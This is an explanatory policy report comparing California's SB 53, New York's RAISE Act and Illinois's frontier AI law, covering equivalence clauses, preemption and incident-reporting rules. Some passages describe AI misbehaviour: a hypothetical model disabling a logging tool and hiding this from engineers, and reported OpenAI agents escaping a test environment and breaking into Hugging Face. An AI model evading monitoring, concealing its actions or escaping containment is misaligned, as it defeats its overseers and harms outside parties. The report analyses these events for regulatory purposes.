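# Interoperability of Frontier AI Rules: How Early State Transparency Laws Are Copied, Recognised and Overridden

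## What frontier AI transparency laws require and how rules can be made to fit together

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of severe harm and to notify the government of serious incidents. California enacted the first such state law in September 2025. New York rewrote its law to match in March 2026, and Illinois adopted a third version that July. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) treats all three as applications of one template. Under each law, developers must write and publish their own safety procedures and face penalties if they break them, but they do not need government approval before releasing a model.

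The same few companies sell models in all three states and in the European Union, which has its own rules, so with each new law they have to work out how much of their existing paperwork they can reuse. Interoperability is the degree to which one set of documents, tests or reports can satisfy several jurisdictions' rules. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), a report funded by Google.org, Faveri, Shank and colleagues define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. They expect it to ease trade, help new firms enter the market and stop multinational firms from seeking out lenient regulators.

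### Which models and companies the laws cover

The state laws define a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later rounds of training that adjust an existing model. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

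Legislators care about what a model can do, which nobody can test before the model exists. A developer can, however, estimate in advance how much computing power training will use. California's act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, directs the state's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

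Compute does well on the first two criteria but is hard to verify. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, relies on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. As of May 2026, those estimates put only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The report therefore concludes that the threshold reaches only xAI and OpenAI. But a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, updated in July 2026, also lists Google and Anthropic among the developers under these laws. The CSIS conclusion looks too narrow, because a model may be missing from Epoch AI's count only because nobody outside the company knows how much compute it used.

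California's legislature used the revenue test to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it conceded in its findings that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill, in 2024, he warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The EU addresses this problem by setting a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and letting its AI Office designate models that fall below it.

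### The four duties

The state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

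A frontier AI framework is the document in which a large frontier developer sets out how it assesses and manages those risks. The developer must publish its framework, and failing to follow it violates the law.

Frontier developers must provide a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report lists basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

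Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state agency by a deadline. The term covers injury or death caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts); harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

Only the California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers, by barring developers from retaliating against safety staff who report grave dangers or violations. New York's act has no whistleblower section, and CSIS records that the protections were dropped from the bill after its first version. METR's summary table omits this difference, listing New York's obligations as the same as California's except for a more detailed framework and faster incident reports.

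### Five ways to make two regimes fit

Alder and Birch are two invented states in one federation. Alder's law requires developers to publish a framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency within ten days. Birch has no such law yet. One developer sells its model in both states.

Birch's legislature could copy Alder's text and change little more than the name of the agency. The developer then writes a single framework for both states, though it still reports each incident twice. Copying requires no negotiation and no trust in Alder's regulator, but the two laws stop matching as soon as one legislature amends its act and the other does not. Faveri and colleagues describe a dilemma for rule-makers. Writing a different rule may improve on the old one, but it makes the overall set of rules more complicated. Copying the old rule makes the set simpler but entrenches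 whatever is copied.

Alternatively, Birch could write its own law, with a five-day deadline, and add an equivalence clause under which its regulator may approve another government's rule. Compliance with an approved rule then counts as compliance with Birch's. If the regulator approves Alder's reporting rule, the developer reports to Alder alone. Birch's regulator can withdraw the approval, and Alder does not have to agree or offer anything in return. The equivalence clause in California's act covers only federal rules on incident reporting, not rules from other states or countries. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would go much further. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could satisfy one of the bill's central duties by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act.

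Under mutual recognition, two states agree to accept each other's approvals, audits or inspections. If Alder and Birch signed such an agreement, an auditor who had examined the developer for Alder would not have to repeat the audit for Birch, even if the two states' rules differed in detail. Each regulator would have to trust the other's inspectors, and there would have to be checks to recognise. Current state laws provide few of these. No official approves a framework in California or New York, and of the three states only Illinois has made independent audits compulsory, from 2028.

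States with different laws can still share a technical standard. Alder and Birch, for example, could both refer to the same published method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, or to the same incident form. A developer could then run the test once and use the results in both states. Much depends on who writes the standard, because they settle questions that the legislatures left open. All three state laws already require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, but none of the laws names a specific standard.

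Under preemption, the federation passes its own law, which overrides conflicting state law. If the federal law is a ceiling with a ten-day deadline, Birch can't keep its five-day deadline and no state may add an audit requirement. If it is a floor, Birch may keep its five-day deadline, and only a state with a deadline longer than ten days has to change it. A floor therefore doesn't guarantee the developer a single rule, as a ceiling does. States can also preempt local governments. California's act displaces city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

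### The layers at which rules match or differ

Calling two laws "aligned" conveys little, because they can agree completely on one point and differ on the next. California's act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their wording, and a layer-by-layer comparison shows where they differ.

| Layer | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on large ones | Same definitions, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
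| What must be written | A framework that describes ten topics | A framework that describes the same ten topics "in detail" |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief |
| Who interprets | Attorney General and courts | The new office, which can write rules, as well as the Attorney General and courts |
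| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Some of these differences burden developers more than others. A developer can report to two recipients by sending two emails, and meet two deadlines by working to the shorter one. Illinois adds little deadline pressure because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets 72 hours (CSIS gives 15 days, which the enrolled text contradicts). Differences in penalties change how much a developer pays for a mistake, but not what it has to do. In both California and New York, smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones can be penalized for failing to do so.

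Differences in the top rows of the table are harder to accommodate because they determine whether a document is required and what it must contain. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments, including six state bills and the EU code of practice, and found that they agree on how to govern a model but disagree on which models and harms to govern. The three states differ from each other mostly in the lower rows, while differences between the states and the EU begin in the first row.

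### How identical wording produces different duties

Regulators can interpret identical wording differently, so comparing statutes side by side does not show every difference in what they require. Suppose Birch has copied Alder's definition of a critical safety incident, including a clause that appears in all three real laws. The clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". During internal use, a model switches off a logging tool and conceals this from the engineers. Nobody is hurt. Alder's regulator takes the clause to require a model capable of mass harm, and the developer's tests have found no such capability. Birch's regulator takes the successful concealment itself to be the increase in risk. The developer therefore has to report the incident in Birch but not in Alder.

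Deadlines raise the same difficulty. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but the act does not define that word. If engineers form a reasonable suspicion on 3 March and confirm it on 12 March, the report is due on 18 March on a strict reading and on 27 March on a lenient one. New York's law removes much of this ambiguity by counting from reasonable belief, which makes the report in this example due on 6 March. Both laws contain other vague phrases. A developer must decide when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report, and when internal use counts as extensive.

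Experts already disagree about whether New York's framework duties differ from California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical, while METR reports that New York requires a more detailed framework. The disagreement is over the words "in detail", and either reading is defensible until someone with authority rules on them.

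In New York that authority belongs to a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The amended act gives the department broad powers of rulemaking and enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the department's new office may consider additional reporting requirements. California's act gives no agency a comparable general power to write rules. New York's office could use its power to follow California's interpretations, and developers would then notice no difference, but the act does not require it to. The law does not take effect until January 2027, so there is no enforcement record to indicate what the office will do.

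### Main laws and bills, September 2025 to December 2026

- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA holds the text).
- December 2025: A federal executive order creates a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to CSIS.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul approves New York's original RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it, as Davis Polk reports.
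- 1 January 2026: California's SB 53 takes effect.
- March 2026: The White House recommends a federal AI law that would preempt state laws.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amendments that align the RAISE Act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.
- June 2026: A federal executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release.
- June 2026: Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630, both similar in structure to the enacted state laws, are still at earlier stages in CSIS's survey.
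- 6 July 2026: Governor J.B. Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
- 2 August 2026: The European AI Office gains the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models, by METR's timetable.
- 31 December 2026: Last day before New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect; Illinois's framework and audit duties follow in January 2028.

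## California's SB 53 and its clause for accepting federal rules

### From a vetoed bill to a narrower law

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That month, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to help California work out how to govern generative AI. Their working group finished in June 2025. In the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offered legislators principles but took no position on any particular bill.

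The group argued that states can try out new policies while working towards harmonisation, which it considered critical to reducing the burden on developers. Other states, the EU, the UK and China were beginning to set standards for frontier AI, and California could either align with them or add to a patchwork of rules. But the group put a condition on alignment. It argued that states have a basic duty to keep their citizens safe, so California should leave a path open for federal action that gives consumers "a comparable degree of protection". SB 53's equivalence clause applies a similar test.

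Bommasani and colleagues concluded that outsiders must be able to check what an AI company claims about safety, because publishing information was not enough. They called this approach "trust but verify". They cited tobacco companies, which had suppressed independent research, and oil companies, which had documented climate risks internally while misrepresenting critical data as governments made policy. They did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but recommended whistleblower protections, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful events.

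SB 53 follows the advice on publication more closely than the advice on verification. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. At least one change made the bill stricter. The committee's analysis of an earlier version gives a catastrophic-risk threshold of 100 deaths, which the final act lowered to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

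Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

Because the act does not require audits, it leaves outside checks largely to the developer. A framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, and each transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

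### Duties, deadlines and penalties

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sets a different clock for each duty.

| Duty | Who must comply | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Review the published framework | Large frontier developers | At least once a year |
| Publish a materially changed framework, with reasons | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Before or at deployment |
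| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery |

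For the 24-hour disclosure, the developer must choose an authority that suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. It does not have to be the Office of Emergency Services. The act makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one without stating whether an emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report, so a cautious developer would file both.

In the framework, a developer must describe its tests for dangerous capabilities and how it secures the weights of unreleased models against theft, responds to incidents, and manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house.

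Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

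Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. A developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. For a company that only just crosses the $500 million revenue threshold, that cap is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The act does not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that ignores its framework for three months has committed one violation or many.

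### Why other legislatures can copy the act

SB 53 requires developers to describe their own approach rather than meet a safety level set by the state. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. One developer might promise to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, while another might promise only that senior managers will consider the test results. Both can comply if they address the required topics and keep their promises.

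A legislature that copies this design doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable or hire scientists to test models. Developers can also reuse their documents elsewhere, since a framework written for California describes the company's practices and contains little that is specific to the state. The act lets a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card companies already publish with new models. The Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

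A state that copies SB 53's text also copies its weaknesses. Because a developer is liable for breaking its own commitments, a precise commitment carries more legal risk than a vague one. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication may discourage this, since customers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks and see when one has become weaker.

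Newsom's signing statement described the act as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Wiener has proposed it as a national standard.

### How the act treats outside standards

SB 53 refers to national and international standards in two places, with different force. The first, in the list of framework topics, requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Read strictly, this means the developer must incorporate some standards and explain how, but a looser reading lets it explain why it has not adopted a given standard. The looser reading fits the rest of the act better, because the same verb applies to all ten topics and the committee understood the bill as asking developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic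 risks.

The other reference is in the California Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance. It must also align its recommendation with a federal definition, as far as the act's purposes allow, but only if a federal law or regulation has adopted that definition.

If Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^27 operations, for example, the department would have to recommend the same figure unless it concluded that the change would undermine the act. The Legislature would still have to vote for the new number. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General issue regulations changing which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with the department's recommendations.

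The department has less reason to consider the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, because it comes from a foreign statute, which is not obviously an "international standard". The department could still consider it when taking input from other governments. The act also does not direct the department to match the thresholds of other states.

### The equivalence clause, step by step

The equivalence clause is in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which covers incident reporting. Subdivisions (h) to (j) set out its procedure. Counsel Stack reproduces the section.

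1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must contain reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require developers to report to California. The office may designate a text that qualifies, but it has no duty to.
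2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California's act.
5. The developer can end the arrangement by withdrawing its declaration. The office must revoke the designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions in step 1.

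The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer that uses it must still publish its framework and transparency reports and send California its summaries of risks from internal use. The clause also accepts only federal rules, so a developer that reports an incident to New York or the European AI Office must still report it to California.

This convenience would leave California with less information. The federal rule need not require that the state receive reports, so the Office of Emergency Services might never hear of an incident that a developer reported only to the federal government. The office's annual summary covers incidents it has reviewed, so the summary could omit such incidents. Enforcement would also become harder, because the Attorney General would have to learn that a developer had missed a federal deadline, perhaps from the federal agency or a whistleblower, before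 penalising it.

The clause may also protect the act in court. Courts can find that a federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state rules even when it does not mention state law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) argues that equivalence clauses make such a finding less likely, because they let a developer follow one federal standard without breaking state law. California's clause can help only with incident reporting, while Illinois's also covers frameworks and audits. Neither clause would help if Congress expressly overrode the state laws.

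### A worked example: 72 hours, then 30 days

Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance that defines critical safety incidents as California does and asks frontier developers to report them within 72 hours of discovery.

Before designating the guidance, the Office of Emergency Services would have to address its 72-hour deadline, which is much stricter than California's 15-day deadline but looser than the state's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. If the office designated the guidance unchanged, a developer could argue that it had three days to report an incident that was about to kill someone, since meeting the federal standard counts as complying with the whole section. The office could refuse to designate the guidance until the federal agency added an emergency rule. This example assumes that the agency adds one and that the office then designates the guidance.

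A large developer declares that it will use the federal standard. At noon on 5 June, its engineers discover an incident that poses no imminent danger. The federal deadline for reporting it is noon on 8 June, but the developer files its report on 12 June. California's ordinary rule would have allowed it until 20 June, but because the developer chose the federal standard, its late report violates California's act.

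The developer could argue against a penalty because the penalty section covers only particular failures. These include failing to report an incident "as required by" section 22757.13, but the list does not mention missing a federal deadline. The Attorney General could reply that the equivalence clause is part of section 22757.13, so a developer that has elected the federal standard must meet it to report as that section requires. The Attorney General's reading seems stronger, because the clause would otherwise create a violation with no consequence. A court could still set a low penalty if the report was four days late and the delay harmed nobody.

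The developer might have avoided the violation by withdrawing its declaration on 7 June. The clause requires no notice period, so the 15-day rule would apparently have applied again before the federal deadline passed. To close this gap, California could specify that a withdrawal applies only to incidents discovered afterwards.

Suppose the federal agency extends its deadline to 30 days on 1 September. That is twice California's limit, which is hard to call substantially equivalent, so the Office of Emergency Services must revoke the designation. But the clause sets no deadline for revoking it. If the developer discovers another incident on 10 September and the office revokes the designation on 1 October, the new federal deadline would be 10 October. California's own deadline would have passed on 25 September, when the designation was still in force.

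Whether a developer that had not yet reported was late would depend on how the office worded its designation. If the regulation referred to the federal guidance as amended from time to time, the developer could argue that it could rely on the 30-day deadline until 1 October. If the regulation referred only to the original version, the 72-hour deadline would still have applied in California and the developer would have been late since 13 September. The clause neither specifies which wording the office must use nor gives developers extra time after a revocation. Another regulator copying the clause could fix both problems by designating a dated version of the federal text and adding a short transition period.

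### Whether voluntary guidance can qualify

The guidance in this example could be voluntary, because the clause expressly includes "guidance documents" and covers texts that either impose requirements or state standards. An agency that recommends a 72-hour deadline has stated a standard, even if it cannot punish anyone who ignores it.

Under the clause, a federal recommendation can be equivalent to a legal duty, because once a developer elects to follow it, failing to do so violates state law. A federal agency with no enforcement powers could therefore write a rule that California's Attorney General enforces, though only against developers that had chosen it. Those developers would gain a single reporting procedure, but could be penalised for failing to follow advice that was optional everywhere else.

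The guidance would still have to concern incident reporting. A federal scheme for testing models before release would not qualify unless it also stated when and how developers should report critical safety incidents. Voluntary guidance is less stable than a statute, because an agency can usually rewrite it without Congress. After each rewrite, the Office of Emergency Services would have to check whether the federal and state standards still matched.

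### The record since January 2026

Little public evidence shows how SB 53 works in practice. Developers post their frameworks on their own websites and do not have to file them with the state, so the act creates no central register. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the act.

By then a watchdog group had alleged a breach. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The accusation depended on what OpenAI had promised, since the act sets no cybersecurity standard of its own. Because OpenAI had published its framework, the Midas Project could compare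 the release with it, but the group could not sue for a penalty itself.

SB 53 faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and press accounts do not mention casualties or damage on the scale of $1 billion.

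The fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer, fits best. The act excludes behaviour during tests designed to elicit that deception, but a test of hacking skills is not necessarily a test of deception. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not show the increase in catastrophic risk that this category requires. The gap results partly from the 2025 amendments, which limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

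In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such conduct closely resembles the Hugging Face attack, and the proposal does not depend on deaths or billion-dollar losses. OpenAI also suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, so it has an interest in what California's law says.

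On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance. Both rest on law that is older and more general than SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support an allegation of unlawful practice, but press accounts of the complaint do not mention the act.

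The older laws offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section lacks. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General can still sue under the older ones. A state that copies SB 53 but lacks a similarly broad consumer-protection law would have fewer options after such an attack.

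The lawsuit also suggests that the act's reporting system has not fully informed the Attorney General. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), though IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint as accusing the company of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages.

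OpenAI disputes this account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson objects that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports the company has published. No court has ruled on the allegations, and they do not establish that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rules, since many of the incidents may fall outside the act's definition and any reports OpenAI filed would be confidential.

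The equivalence clause appears to be unused. In September 2026, Morrison Foerster described designation as something state agencies could do in future and named no federal text that California had accepted. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by then, although the clause also allows the state to designate suitable guidance. The first official incident figures should come from the Office of Emergency Services, which must report annually from 1 January 2027. The act requires the information to be anonymised and aggregated, so the reports may show how many incidents the office reviewed but not which developers reported them.

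## New York's RAISE Act, rewritten to match California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill differed from SB 53 in design and was stricter in several respects. Nine months later, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that replaced the whole text, mostly with California's wording.

### The bill that passed in June 2025

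Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Bores originally argued that AI companies should write a safety plan, have a third party review it, protect employees who flag risks and disclose major security incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators removed the outside audits and the employee protections before the final vote, so the governor's later rewrite did not cause either omission. Bores's office explained that New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

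The strictest duty remaining in the text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was a ban on large developers deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The text did not leave it to the developer to decide whether a model was too dangerous, although MultiState describes the ban that way. The Attorney General could have argued that a developer had misjudged the risk and asked a court to stop the deployment. "Deploying" also included in-house use other than development and testing, so a company could not have avoided the ban by keeping a model off the market.

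Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They had to show state officials their safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

### How the governor replaced the text

New York's governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later change it. The legislature passes the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, as a separate bill. Some make technical corrections, while others substantially weaken the original. The governor has leverage because she can veto the original bill if the two sides don't agree on changes.

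The RAISE Act did not reach Hochul until 9 December 2025, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on amendments, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) explains. Her draft amendments replaced the entire bill with language copied almost verbatim from SB 53.

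An unnamed source quoted by Lapowsky in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* described Hochul's message as "Take it or leave it." In City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), unnamed sources close to the talks expected a veto if her draft rewrite was her final offer. Her spokesperson did not directly address the prospect of a veto. The evidence for the rewrite is stronger than the evidence for a veto threat, because City & State received a copy of the draft.

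Hochul explained in a memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her criticism was fair, since the bill never defined an unreasonable risk or an appropriate safeguard. But her draft removed the duties that relied on those terms instead of defining the terms.

Hochul and legislators reached a compromise, and she signed the original bill on 19 December. Legislators had won back a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which her draft had extended to 15 days, and stronger wording on safety frameworks. They also secured a new oversight office, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

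For the next three months, the signed act differed from the law everyone expected. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists both the original bill's $100 million spending test and an oversight office that only the amendments would create. The amendments cleared the second chamber on 11 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

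The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. On a literal reading, the stricter version was in force for eight days before the amendments repealed it and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. A state using this procedure could avoid this by giving the original bill a later start date.

### What changed between the two versions

The amended law is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also known as S8828.

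| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a distilled model costing more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who bears the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
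| Deploying a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Court orders | Attorney General may seek an injunction | No equivalent provision |

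The switch from spending to revenue matters most for a company that has built a powerful model but has little revenue. Suppose a start-up has spent $300 million training frontier models and earns $50 million a year. Under the June bill, it would have had to follow every rule. Under the amended law, it must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a frontier AI framework and faces no civil penalty for failing to report.

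The amended law also drops the separate test for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. Lapowsky reports that legislators included this test to cover companies such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained its models this way. A distilled model now counts only if it passes the 10^26 threshold itself.

Some of the changes strengthened the bill. The threshold for severe harm fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and some duties now apply to frontier developers of any size. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, which the June bill did not require.

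The amended law no longer contains the ban on deployment, but like California's, it requires a developer to follow its own framework, including any ban on deployment the developer has written into it.

The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The June bill covered a model acting on its own initiative, the theft or escape of model weights, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. These events counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's definition, which requires actual harm except where a model deceives its developer. Lapowsky and City & State both overlook that exception when they describe the California wording as covering only harm that has already occurred.

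The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates the difference, because it looks like both autonomous behaviour and a failure of controls. If the June bill had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours, although it could have disputed whether the attack showed a greater risk of mass harm. New York copied California's definition, including the gap that may have let the attack go unreported in California.

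### What New York kept or added

The amended law keeps the June bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and lets developers amend a report after filing it. It also adopts California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent danger.

Alston & Bird (2026) point out that the Department of Financial Services now also oversees AI developers outside the financial industry. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives reports from developers and the public, and must publish an annual summary from 2028. The office may also write rules to implement the act. The act suggests three subjects for further reporting or publication requirements: information gathered after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office.

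Under section 1428, large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially changes.

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, along with anyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. If the developer's ultimate parent is publicly traded, it need only name owners of at least 50 per cent. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or about $365,000 a year, a small sum for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

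DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have registered as large frontier developers, so journalists and researchers can see which companies should have frameworks. In California, outsiders have to work out for themselves which companies count as large frontier developers. Registration is not a licence, because the act sets no safety test that a developer must pass.

New York also altered California's equivalence clause, which lets a developer follow an approved federal standard for reporting incidents. A developer that uses New York's version must send DIGIT a copy of each federal report at the same time. This takes the developer almost no extra work and prevents the loss of information that California's version allows.

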